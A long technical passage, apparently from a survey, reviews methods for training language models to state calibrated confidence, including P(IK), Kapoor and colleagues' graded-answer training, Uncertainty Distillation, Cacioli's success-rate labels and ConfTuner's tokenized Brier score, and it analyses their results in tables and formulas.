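P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the model had been trained on questions without added context. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the largest model gave 18%. When Kadavath and colleagues added a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. On GSM8K problems, it generally rose as the prompt included more of a worked solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but less than good hints did, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

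A model could do much of this by judging how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues raised that possibility and compared two 12-billion-parameter models pretrained on different data. Each model's P(IK) was only about six percentage points higher on questions that it alone answered correctly than on questions that only the other model answered correctly.

### One mark for each answer

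Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, included the model's answer in the training example and cut the labelling to a single mark. They worked with six open-weight models: LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers a question under greedy decoding.
2. A grader marks the answer right or wrong.
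3. The researchers train the model to predict the mark from the question and the answer together.

They drew about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets, covering subjects such as science, mathematics, common sense and reading comprehension.

The loss is the one given above, with the success rate s replaced by the mark z (1 or 0). No training example contains a percentage, but the model can still learn to state one. If it can't tell 100 answers apart and 70 of them are right, the loss is lowest at q = 0.7. If it can tell some of the right answers from the wrong ones, it lowers the loss further by giving them different probabilities, which Lin and colleagues' labels discouraged.

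Lin and colleagues had trained the probability GPT-3 gives to the word "True" on the same kind of right-or-wrong grades, but only for arithmetic. Kapoor and colleagues used much more varied data.

A program can grade multiple-choice answers by checking the letter. For open-ended answers, Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, to save time and money, to compare the model's answer with the reference answer. They checked this grader against their own judgment on five subjects. The accuracy calculated from GPT-3.5 Turbo's marks differed from the accuracy calculated from their own by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The difference was 4.5 points for GPT-4 and 16.8 for searching for the reference answer's exact wording.

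Compared with human grading, GPT-3.5 Turbo got at least 8.7% of its marks in that check wrong on average. The true rate is probably higher, because correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked correct cancel out in an accuracy figure. GPT-3.5 Turbo also graded the open-ended test answers, so a model that learned the patterns in its grading, including its mistakes, would look better calibrated than it was.

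### Three designs

Kapoor and colleagues compared three ways of turning a question and an answer into a probability:

- **Probe.** A small neural network reads the activations in the model's last layer. The model's own weights stay frozen, so the probe can use only information that is already there.
- **LoRA.** The same small network reads the last layer, but training also adjusts the model through rank-8 LoRA matrices, so the activations themselves can change.
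- **LoRA with a worded question.** The prompt asks whether the answer is correct and offers two options, "i" for no and "ii" for yes. LoRA training raises the probability of the right option, and the confidence is the probability of the "yes" token.

The test questions came from MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Kapoor and colleagues also made an open-ended version by removing the choices.

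Before measuring ECE they applied *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores for the two options by a constant T fitted to 2,000 held-out answers. A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50% without changing the order, so it can improve calibration but not AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues had found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that a T of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

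Even the frozen probe beat the untrained methods on the multiple-choice questions, but good results on the open-ended ones required both LoRA and the worded question. This is likely because the model has already learned in pretraining what it means for an answer to be correct, and the wording lets training build on that. A new output layer has to learn to predict correctness from the graded answers alone.

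One untrained method sampled ten answers and measured the share of their probability that went to answers agreeing with the main one. It was well calibrated but ranked answers poorly. Asking the model for a written percentage ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained designs did, but calibration was poor even after temperature scaling. Across the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models, more capable models were no better calibrated when prompted for a confidence. The best prompted model had a lower AUROC than the worst fine-tuned model, LLaMA-2 7B.

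These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now useful mainly for comparing methods. The paper's argument that prompting isn't enough is also weaker than it was, because some 2026 models do much better without special training, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6.

### A penalty for moving too far

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model more than the task requires. Kapoor and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss, which grows as the tuned model's token probabilities move away from the original model's. An appendix gives it as the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Let p be the original model's probabilities for the next token, r the tuned model's, and m the average of the two. The penalty is

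$$\text{JSD}(p \,\|\, r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(r \,\|\, m), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree and can't exceed log 2. A constant sets its weight relative to the cross-entropy. The main text calls the penalty KL, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the formula, but the appendix explains that KL alone didn't work well enough in either direction.

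Averaged over the six models, the penalty had a large effect on calibration and almost none on ranking:

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 29.9% | 70.2% |
| With the penalty | 10.8% | 71.6% |

So the tuned models ranked answers about equally well with or without the penalty, but without it their confidences were poorly calibrated. Overfitting is a plausible cause, though Kapoor and colleagues don't test this. A model that memorizes its training examples can lower its training loss by pushing their probabilities towards 0 and 1, and it then makes similarly extreme predictions about new answers, which it can't judge nearly as well.

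### How many graded answers it takes

Graded answers are expensive when only a specialist can mark them, so Kapoor and colleagues repeated the training with smaller datasets, down to 200 examples. On open-ended MMLU, about 1,000 examples were enough to beat the untrained classifier and the sampling method, and they describe 1,000 as almost as valuable as 20,000. Calibration and ranking kept improving with more data, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 examples.

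This requires far fewer graded answers than Kadavath and colleagues' method, which would need 30,000 for 1,000 questions. The small number also suggests that training mostly taught the models to use information they already had, as Lin and colleagues had inferred from their few-shot results. However, the thousand examples came from a broad mixture of datasets, and training on the same number from a single source might not generalize as well.

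At least one attempt to use a similar method on a newer model worked less well. *Do Language Models know what they know?*, an informal post on the forum of the AI developer Nous Research, describes LoRA training on about 20,000 graded answers from a Phi-4 model. Its author kept only answers on which three automatic graders agreed. The preliminary results were "not substantially better than baselines". The post gives too little detail to explain the difference, but it is a reason to doubt that a thousand graded answers will always be enough.

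### A "yes" token instead of a written number

Kapoor and colleagues' best design expresses confidence only as a token probability, so it isn't verbalized confidence. If the tuned model generated its reply, a user would see the same "yes" for an answer at 55% and one at 99%. To show the difference, software has to read the probability and display it.

This has some advantages. The confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, not only values that appeared as labels. Training needs only a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, so nobody has to choose a target percentage. And since the judgment is a separate step, one model can judge answers from another, including a commercial model whose weights are secret.

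One drawback is that the judging model must expose its token probabilities. Another is that the answering model can't mention its confidence in conversation or use it later in the same reply. Kapoor and colleagues use the original weights to answer and the tuned weights to judge, and say they would prefer a single model that does both.

Their experiments therefore show that a model can learn to estimate its chance of being right from a small set of graded answers, but not that it can learn to write the estimate down. They compared the trained "yes" probability only with written percentages from untrained models, so we can't tell from this comparison which would do better if both were trained. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also separates the two tasks. Its training prompt ends in "yes" or "no", and a separate prompt asks for a written percentage with two decimal places.

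### Transfer to other questions

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the trained confidence still worked when the question format changed. They trained on multiple-choice MMLU and tested on the open-ended version, then did the reverse. With LoRA and the worded question, the results were almost as good as when the formats matched. Moving from multiple choice to open-ended was harder, and the frozen probe transferred poorly in that direction. The LoRA design trained on multiple choice outperformed a probe trained on the open-ended questions.

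Changing the subject matter of the questions also had little effect. The main training mixture contained almost nothing from the social sciences, yet the models did about as well on those parts of MMLU as on the rest. That is encouraging, but an economics question in MMLU still looks much like a science question in the training data, since both have short factual answers and similar wording.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the tuned models on questions from the SelfAware dataset, some of which have no known answer. The models were calibrated on the answerable questions. They gave lower confidence than the untrained classifier to answers to the unanswerable ones, even though their training data did not deliberately include such questions. A model could use low confidence as a reason to decline to answer.

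The hardest test was programming, which was absent from the training data. Three models wrote solutions to 62 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews:

| Model | Problems solved | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 41.0% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 70.2% | 21.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% |
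| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 47.1% | 70.2% |

Ranking improved for all three models, but calibration improved only for Mistral 7B. LLaMA-2 7B solved only two of the 62 problems, so its AUROC is fragile, and it would have had an ECE of just 3.2% if it had given every solution a confidence of zero. As with Kadavath and colleagues' arithmetic result, the models carried over some ability to tell better answers from worse ones, but their confidence was often far from their actual accuracy.

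Kapoor and colleagues also ran experiments with swapped answers and with one model judging another. The results suggest that the models learned partly to recognize hard questions and that little of their skill depended on private information about their own answers.

### People who saw the confidence

Calibrated confidence helps only if people use it. Kapoor and colleagues recruited 181 people in the United States through the recruitment website Prolific and gave each 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Most participants saw an answer from an AI model, and many also saw a confidence percentage. The main comparison used answers from Mistral 7B Instruct. An earlier version used answers from GPT-3.5, which were right so often that participants nearly always accepted them.

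The confidence came from an untrained classifier, a fine-tuned classifier or a random number, according to Kapoor and colleagues' conference slides. About 20 people saw each kind. With the fine-tuned classifier, participants agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high and less often when it was low. The untrained classifier gave similar confidences to most answers, which did little to help participants judge which answers were right. Participants generally didn't adjust their decisions to the random numbers, perhaps because they learned after each question whether the model had been right and could see that the numbers were worthless.

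Following the model's confidence did little to raise average scores. Accuracy differed most between people who had help from a model and people who had none, and adding a confidence mainly helped the weakest performers. That last finding is tentative because each group had about 20 people, which makes the bottom quarter about five. Kapoor and colleagues call the whole study preliminary.

In their comments, one participant reported agreeing almost automatically whenever the model's confidence was above 45%, and another was comfortable with anything above 40%. Those cutoffs are sensible for someone who doesn't know the answer, since a random guess among four choices is right only 25% of the time. A participant with some knowledge of the subject would need a higher cutoff, and one wrote that they kept their own answer when the model's confidence was low and they thought they knew better.

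## Labels from repeated sampling: Uncertainty Distillation, 2025

Kapoor and colleagues trained on right-or-wrong marks, so their examples contained no percentage or phrase for the model to write. Researchers can create such a label by asking a model the same question many times. If seven of its ten answers are "Sydney", that answer has an *agreement rate* of 70%, and researchers can base the confidence label on this rate. Each label applies to one answer to one question, whereas a label in the GPT-3 experiment applied to a whole type of question.

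*Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a complete training method. Distillation usually means training a small model to reproduce the output of a large one. Here the model learns to state, in a single answer, roughly the confidence that would be estimated from a hundred sampled answers, which take more compute to generate. A 2024 workshop paper, *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences*, describes the same procedure, with preliminary results for a smaller model on one question-answering task. In the same year, Shudong Liu and colleagues proposed in *Can LLMs Learn Uncertainty on Their Own?* that a model could learn to express uncertainty by self-training, or training on material derived from its own output.

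### From a hundred answers to one label

The method has six steps:

1. The model answers each training question N times under sampling. Hager and colleagues drew 100 samples per question from their two chat models and 1,000 from smaller models.
2. A program groups the answers that mean the same. With multiple-choice and very short answers, it only has to extract the answer and ignore punctuation and capital letters. Longer answers would probably need a second language model to judge whether two of them agree.
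3. Each group of n answers gets the score f = n/N, which is its agreement rate.
4. An answer key shows which groups are right. A regression then converts f into c(f), an estimate of how often answers with that agreement rate are right.
5. The program replaces c(f) with one of five phrases, each covering 20 percentage points, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and adds the phrase to the answer.
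6. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the answer and the phrase together.

The fourth step uses *isotonic regression*. With z_i again as the right-or-wrong mark, it looks for the function c that solves

$$\min_{c}\ \sum_i \bigl(c(f_i) - z_i\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to } c(f) \le c(f') \text{ whenever } f \le f'$$

The solution is a step function that never decreases as agreement rises. On each step, c equals the fraction of that step's answers that were correct. If answers with 65% agreement are correct slightly less often than answers with 60%, the regression merges the two levels into one step.

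Hager and colleagues call the questions for this regression "held-out" because the model should not have seen them in its earlier training. The same questions also supply the examples for fine-tuning.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and says Sydney seven times, Canberra twice and Melbourne once. On the held-out questions, answers with 70% agreement were right 55% of the time. The label for Sydney is therefore 55%, or "medium confidence" on the five-phrase scale. Without the correction, it would be 70%, or "high confidence".

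If 55% of the answers with 70% agreement are correct, a model that states 55% for them has an expected Brier score of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. A model that states 70% adds (0.70 − 0.55)² = 0.0225, for a total of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% every time.

### Training without the correction

Hager and colleagues tested the correction by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters, with and without it. The questions came from SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test about social situations. AUROC was 0.784 with the correction and 0.680 without it.

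A gain in AUROC is surprising, because the correction c never ranks a low-agreement answer above a high-agreement one and so can't improve the ranking in the labels. The gain probably arises because the labels use only five phrases. If a chat model gives the same answer in most of its samples, most of the raw agreement rates fall in the top band, and nearly all the training examples end in "very high confidence". Correction lowers the rates and can spread them over several phrases, which gives the model a distinction to learn.

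The correction made much less difference for smaller models that were already well calibrated. For T5-base, an older Google model that Hager and colleagues first trained on the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, AUROC was 0.804 with the correction and 0.800 without it. For Instruct-T5, a larger T5 model that they trained to follow instructions, AUROC was 0.751 either way.

For another model, FLAN-T5, the correction slightly reduced AUROC, from 0.883 to 0.873. FLAN-T5 had already been trained on the questions used to fit the correction. Models usually do better on questions they have trained on, so a correction fitted to those questions is likely to set confidence too high on new ones. The developers of most large models don't publish their training data, so outside researchers can rarely be sure that a question is new to the model.

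### Results on two chat models

The main experiments used the Llama model and Ministral-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Hager and colleagues trained each one on 20,000 questions from MMLU or SocialIQA and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. These are the AUROCs:

| Source of confidence | MMLU: Ministral | MMLU: Llama | SocialIQA: Ministral | SocialIQA: Llama |
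|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty Distillation | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.632 | 0.784 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.627 | 0.644 | 0.600 | 0.531 |
| Prompting for a phrase, no training | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| P(IK), trained on internal activations | 0.555 | 0.669 | 0.587 | 0.595 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.471 | 0.550 | 0.491 | 0.505 |
| Grouping 20 samples at test time | 0.667 | 0.646 | 0.603 | 0.601 |

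Uncertainty Distillation ranks first in every column. The comparison with token probabilities is reasonable because Hager and colleagues applied isotonic regression to those as well. Prompting alone was nearly useless. When the untrained Llama model answered SocialIQA questions, 68.4% of its answers in the lowest confidence band were right, compared with 65.1% in the highest.

The last row is harder to interpret. For Llama on SocialIQA, a model trained on its own agreement rates has an AUROC 0.18 higher than a method that draws fresh samples and measures agreement directly, which would not normally be expected. One likely reason is that Hager and colleagues sorted every continuous score into five bands before computing AUROC. Sorting makes the scores comparable with the phrases but creates ties. If most of a method's scores fall into one band, its AUROC moves towards 0.5 even when the original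 scores ranked the answers well. The bands may therefore explain part of the margins over the rival methods.

A user who accepts only answers marked "high" or "very high" would see accuracy of 75.9% to 83.3%, compared with 53.2% to 71.2% across all answers. Grouping 20 samples did better only for Ministral on MMLU, at 82.1% compared with 76.6%. Hager and colleagues plot accuracy for each phrase instead of giving an ECE, because a phrase has no exact numerical value. For Llama, accuracy rises with stated confidence roughly as it should.

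Hager and colleagues report no notable loss of answer accuracy, but one of the four results does show a notable loss. On MMLU, the trained Llama model answered 53.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.3% for the untrained model when a prompt asked for an answer and a confidence. The other three losses on this comparison were between 0.9 and 3.6 points. The choice of prompt may account for some of the MMLU gap, since the untrained Llama model got only 51.1% right with the prompt they used for sampling.

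Most of the computation happens before training. Sampling for SocialIQA took 350 hours on A100 GPUs, while fine-tuning took about six GPU-hours per model. After training, each answer needs only a few extra tokens. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, also try to avoid sampling at test time, but they train a separate small model to predict the spread of answers from the question, so the confidence doesn't appear in the answering model's text.

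### Wrong answers among the training examples

Hager and colleagues always include the correct sampled answers in the training data, each with its own confidence phrase. They can also include wrong answers, which tend to have low agreement across samples and so add examples of low confidence. But the training loss covers the answer as well as the phrase, so the model also learns to give those wrong answers.

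With no wrong answers in its training data, Instruct-T5 had an AUROC of 0.723 and answered 52.9% of the test questions correctly. With two wrong answers for each right one, its AUROC rose to 0.751 but its accuracy fell to 44.9%, a poor trade-off for most uses. FLAN-T5 was much less sensitive to the mixture, and its accuracy stayed between 60.9% and 62.0%. Hager and colleagues used one wrong answer per question for the two chat models.

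Accuracy can fall even further. When T5-base was trained with two wrong answers per question, its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 81.1% to 71.1%. Its AUROC was 0.805, only slightly better than the 0.771 from token probabilities.

Instruct-T5 learned about low confidence from right answers alone. A right answer that appears in only 100 of 1,000 samples has 10% agreement and usually gets a low label. Such examples teach the model to express doubt without teaching it to give wrong answers.

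### Agreement rate and success rate

The main alternative is the success rate, which Kadavath and colleagues had already used to train P(IK). In the example about Australia it is 20%, because two of the ten samples say Canberra. The table shows the labels that each method would give, with made-up corrections for the two smaller groups:

| Sampled answer | Agreement rate | Corrected agreement rate | Success rate |
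|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, 7 of 10 (wrong) | 70% | 55% | 20% |
| Canberra, 2 of 10 (right) | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Melbourne, 1 of 10 (wrong) | 10% | 5% | 20% |

Agreement rates wrongly rank Sydney above Canberra. They will give a better order on most questions if the model's most common answer is usually right. Success rates can't rank the answers because all three get the same label. Wang and colleagues therefore combine the success rate with whether the individual answer is correct.

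Unlike a success rate, an agreement rate doesn't require an answer key, so it would allow training on questions that nobody has answered, such as those users send to a chat service. Uncertainty Distillation loses most of this advantage because it uses an answer key both for the correction and to decide which answers to include. In principle, a researcher could fit the correction on a few thousand questions with known answers and apply it to a much larger set without them. That would work only if agreement predicted accuracy about equally well in both sets.

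Grouping long answers also takes more work than grading them, because it requires comparing samples with each other instead of comparing each sample with one reference answer.

Both rates are estimates, and they have the same random error. If an answer has probability p of appearing in a sample, the share observed in n independent samples has variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

and the same formula holds for the success rate, with p as the probability of a right answer. For p = 0.7, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points with ten samples, 4.6 with 100 and 1.4 with 1,000. One of Hager and colleagues' phrases covers 20 points, so a label based on ten samples will often land in a neighbouring band. In their tests on SQuAD, using too few samples clearly lowered AUROC, but the benefit of adding more became steadily smaller.

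Random error does limited damage, because the errors in thousands of labels partly cancel out during training. Small samples also systematically inflate agreement rates when the label describes only the most common answer. Suppose a model is guessing among five answers, each with a true probability of 20%. In ten samples, the largest group will usually contain three or four answers, so its agreement rate will usually be 30% or 40%. The held-out correction can remove this error if it uses the same number of samples. Success rates don't have this error, because calculating them doesn't involve selecting the largest group.

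Drawing more samples helps little when a model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues drew 50 samples per question from a reasoning model, and 61% of their initial labels were still exactly 0 or 1.

### The same wrong answer every time

Agreement between samples doesn't indicate accuracy when a model has learned something false. If all ten samples say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the agreement rate is 100%, the same as for a fact the model knows. Because no sample says Canberra, the only training example this question can supply is a wrong answer with a high confidence label.

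The held-out correction can only partly fix this problem. Suppose a model gives the same answer every time it is sampled on each of 1,000 questions, and 850 of these answers are right. Without the correction, all 1,000 labels are 100%, and a model that reproduced them would have a Brier score of 0.15. With the correction, all the labels are 85% and the score is 0.1275. The labels are now calibrated for the group, but the 150 wrong answers have the same label as the 850 right ones, so the AUROC within the group is 0.5. On the five-phrase scale, the correction wouldn't change the labels, because 85% and 100% are both "very high confidence".

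The correction is also an average over a particular set of questions. In another subject, perhaps one full of popular misconceptions, only 40% of the model's unanimous answers might be right, but nothing in the labels would teach it to state less than 85% there.

Hager and colleagues don't measure how many errors arose this way. For Llama on MMLU, 24.1% of the answers marked "high" or "very high" were wrong. Some of these were presumably consistent mistakes, and the fine-tuned model may have given others high confidence because it hadn't learned how much its answers varied.

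Methods that skip the correction keep the full error in their labels. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) samples ten answers per question and uses how much they differ in meaning as a proxy for the model's true uncertainty. Its main change is to train the smaller model on varied sentences instead of fixed phrases. Commercial models such as GPT-5 write these sentences for each of five confidence levels. The varied wording may sound more natural, but a wrong answer that the model gives consistently is still labeled with a confident sentence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) replaces the count of matching answers with the output of a probe on the model's internal activations.

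### Success rates as labels, 2026

Success-rate labels avoid this failure, because ten identical wrong answers have a success rate of zero. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried them on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google chat model. Despite the title, the labels depend on how many samples are correct, not on how well they agree. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and converted the number correct into a percentage, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then used LoRA to train the model on its most common answer to each question and this percentage.

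Cacioli preregistered the plan, as he had in his study of untrained models. The preregistered version failed, with AUROC on 1,000 new questions falling from 0.554 to 0.509, and the plan's rules required him to stop.

The problem came from a filter. To avoid training on false statements, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right. Most of these had ten correct samples, so nearly every label was 95% and the model saw almost no examples of low confidence. When Hager and colleagues trained only on right answers, they avoided this problem because their data could include right answers that the model gave only occasionally.

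Cacioli then ran an unregistered second experiment on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled percentages reached 0.501, so the improvement came from the content of the labels, not from practice in writing percentages.

The tuned model used only two confidence levels. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498, of which 77.1% were right. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18. The labels made this outcome likely, because the untuned model's ten samples were all right on 963 of the 2,000 questions and all wrong on 729. For these questions, about 85% of the total, the first sample would have given the same label as all ten, so Cacioli could have avoided most of the sampling by grading one answer per question, as Kapoor and colleagues did.

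Cacioli compares the stated confidence's AUROC of 0.774 with the ten-sample count's 0.999 and concludes that the model retained about three-quarters of the signal. This comparison is misleading because the count uses the answer key, which a user who needs a confidence doesn't have. Two signals that don't use the test answers are better baselines. The spread of the untuned model's probabilities for its first token had an AUROC of 0.701, and a probe on its last layer reached 0.805. The stated confidence was therefore more informative than the first-token measure, but probably less informative than the model's internal activations.

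The tuned model also gave fewer right answers, down from 57.2% to 49.7%. Something other than training on wrong answers must have caused much of this drop, because accuracy fell by a similar amount, to 49.6%, in the registered version, which trained only on questions whose most common answer was right. Wrong answers in the training data may have contributed, given what happened to Instruct-T5, but removing them would not have been enough to protect accuracy.

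## Training without a confidence label: ConfTuner, 2025

ConfTuner, a method from the National University of Singapore, changes the training loss so that a model can learn to write its confidence as a number from right-or-wrong marks on single answers. Collecting these marks takes much less work than using repeated sampling to give each training answer its own percentage, which requires researchers to generate and grade from ten to a thousand answers per question. Kapoor and colleagues had already trained on right-or-wrong marks, but their models expressed confidence as the probability of a "yes" token.

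### Why ordinary fine-tuning fails on right-or-wrong labels

The obvious way to turn marks into labels is to write "100%" after each right answer and "0%" after each wrong one. Suppose a model answers two-thirds of a certain kind of question correctly but can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Of 300 training examples, 200 end in "100%" and 100 in "0%". If the model gives "100%" probability q and "0%" probability 1 − q, cross-entropy is lowest when q equals the share of right answers, as it was for P(IK). Here the lowest average loss is 0.637, at q = 0.667, compared with 0.838 at q = 0.9.

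So training gives "100%" a probability of 0.667, which is the model's chance of being right. But the user sees only the printed text, and greedy decoding prints "100%" after all 300 answers. The Brier score is 0.333, worse than the 0.25 for always stating 50%. Sampling has an even worse expected Brier score of 0.444, because it prints "0%" after a third of the answers regardless of which ones are wrong. Training doesn't teach the model to print "67%", because that figure never appears in the training data.

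If the model can partly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, greedy decoding outputs "100%" when the model estimates that an answer is more likely right than wrong, and "0%" otherwise. The Gemma model that Cacioli trained ended up with similar behavior, stating only 5% or 95%.

Cross-entropy also treats every wrong number alike, no matter how far it is from the label, as *REAL* (2026) points out in a discussion of models that output scores. If the label is "70%", a model's loss is no lower when it favors "71%" over "5%".

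One remedy is to keep the training the same and change how software reads the result. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) recommends using the mean of the model's distribution over numbers, instead of the most probable number, when the metric is squared error. In the example, the mean is 0.667 × 100% + 0.333 × 0%, or 66.7%, which is correct. But the software needs the token probabilities to compute the mean, and the model would still write 100%.

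### The tokenized Brier score

In *ConfTuner*, Yibo Li, Jiaying Wu, Miao Xiong and Bryan Hooi change the loss so that the most probable number is the correct confidence. The model answers a question, and a grader marks the answer z = 1 if it is right and z = 0 if it is wrong. At the point where the model would then write its confidence, the method uses only a fixed set of confidence tokens, 0, 1, ..., N, where token k stands for a confidence of k/N. With N = 100, these are whole percentages.

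Let f_k be the raw score that the model gives to token k. The method converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over the confidence tokens alone:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(f_k)}{\sum_{j=0}^{N}\exp(f_j)}$$

The loss, which Li and colleagues call the *tokenized Brier score*, is the squared error of each token's value, weighted by the token's probability:

$$\ell(q, z) = \sum_{k=0}^{N} q_k \left(z - \frac{k}{N}\right)^2$$

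This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it sampled its confidence from these tokens. After a wrong answer, the penalty is 1 for "100%", 0.449 for "67%" and 0 for "0%".

A single example therefore always pushes the model towards one end of the scale. The middle wins only on average over many examples. If the answer has probability p of being right, stating k/N has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) plus the squared distance between k/N and p. Weighting these scores by the tokens' probabilities gives the expected loss:

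$$p(1-p) + \sum_{k=0}^{N} q_k\left(\frac{k}{N}-p\right)^2$$

The sum is a weighted average of the squared distances, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token nearest to p. If p lies exactly halfway between two tokens, either one minimizes the loss.

For the model that is right two times in three, the two losses favor quite different behavior:

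| The model's probabilities | Expected cross-entropy | Expected tokenized Brier score | Greedy decoding prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 on "100%", 0.333 on "0%" | 0.637 (lowest) | 0.444 | 100% |
| All on "100%" | infinite | 0.333 | 100% |
| All on "67%" | infinite | 0.222 (lowest) | 67% |

It matters that the loss averages the squared errors of the tokens and doesn't take the squared error of their average. *REAL* describes an earlier loss of the second type, called RAFT. With μ for the mean of the model's distribution over the tokens, the two are related by

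$$\sum_{k} q_k\left(z-\frac{k}{N}\right)^2 = (z-\mu)^2 + \text{Var}_q\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)$$

Any distribution with the right mean, including the one in the table's top row, minimizes the squared error of the mean, (z − μ)². This is enough if software reads the mean, but greedy decoding from the top-row distribution would print "100%". The tokenized Brier score adds the variance to this squared error, which penalizes the model for splitting its probability between distant numbers.

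ConfTuner gives the model the incentive of a proper scoring rule without the reinforcement learning that Lin and colleagues had preferred in principle. It can do this because the model states its confidence as one token from a short list, so ConfTuner can compute the expected score exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

### Training on 2,000 answers

Li and colleagues trained three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, with rank-8 LoRA. They used training questions from HotpotQA, which usually require combining several facts. The Llama model used the 0–100 scale, and the other two used 0–9, where 9 means certain.

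ConfTuner needed only about 2,000 training questions with one answer each. In a test of training sets with up to 10,000 examples, Llama already did well with about 2,000. Training took four minutes on four A40 GPUs. SaySelf, which takes its confidence labels from agreement between samples, needed 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions and two hours of training.

For the Llama model, ConfTuner added an ordinary cross-entropy term to keep the output close to the original model's. Without it, the model sometimes left out the confidence or repeated itself. The tokenized Brier score can't prevent this because it only compares confidence tokens with each other and doesn't penalize writing something else. The extra term cut Llama's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.072 to 0.041, but it raised Ministral's from 0.103 to 0.180. The main results use whichever version had the lower ECE for each model, so they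 may slightly overstate how well the method works.

The paper also compares ConfTuner with the untrained models, an "Ensemble" that averages stated confidences over three prompts, and LACIE. LACIE trains a model to prefer responses that are confident and right, or doubtful and wrong, and uses another model to judge how confident a response sounds. It was usually the strongest alternative to ConfTuner. The right-hand columns average results on four datasets that none of the models were trained on in these experiments: GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with hidden reasoning steps) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

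| Model | Method | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Four unseen datasets: ECE | Four unseen datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Untrained | 0.480 | 0.688 | 0.226 | 0.568 |
| Llama | LACIE | 0.295 | 0.723 | 0.225 | 0.598 |
| Llama | ConfTuner | 0.041 | 0.738 | 0.125 | 0.658 |
| Qwen | Untrained | 0.631 | 0.686 | 0.315 | 0.598 |
| Qwen | LACIE | 0.552 | 0.714 | 0.287 | 0.628 |
| Qwen | ConfTuner | 0.421 | 0.718 | 0.254 | 0.678 |
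| Ministral | Untrained | 0.677 | 0.520 | 0.380 | 0.522 |
| Ministral | LACIE | 0.563 | 0.651 | 0.320 | 0.562 |
| Ministral | ConfTuner | 0.103 | 0.791 | 0.210 | 0.654 |

ConfTuner had the best ECE in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best AUROC in 13. One exception was Ministral on StrategyQA, where ConfTuner's AUROC was 0.515, close to chance, and the Ensemble's was 0.622.

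The most impressive result is Llama's calibration on TriviaQA. The trained model got 33% of the HotpotQA test questions right and 72% of the TriviaQA ones. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.039, whereas it would have been near 0.39 if training had only taught the model to state about 33%. The model must have raised its average confidence by more than 30 points on the questions it was better at, even though the fine-tuning data contained no trivia. Llama did less well on other datasets. On TruthfulQA, its ECE was 0.196 and its AUROC was 0.574, below the Ensemble's 0.604. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead, its AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.682 to 0.598.

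Much of the improvement is in how closely the stated confidences match accuracy. Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner with the probability that untrained Llama assigns to its answer being true. Averaged over the five datasets, the AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.674 for ConfTuner and 0.669 for the untrained probability, and on TriviaQA the untrained probability did better, at 0.775 against 0.682. But the untrained probability had a far worse ECE, at 0.343 against 0.108 for ConfTuner. For Llama at least, ConfTuner mostly taught the model to write down better-calibrated confidences, which ranked its answers about as well as the untrained probability already did.

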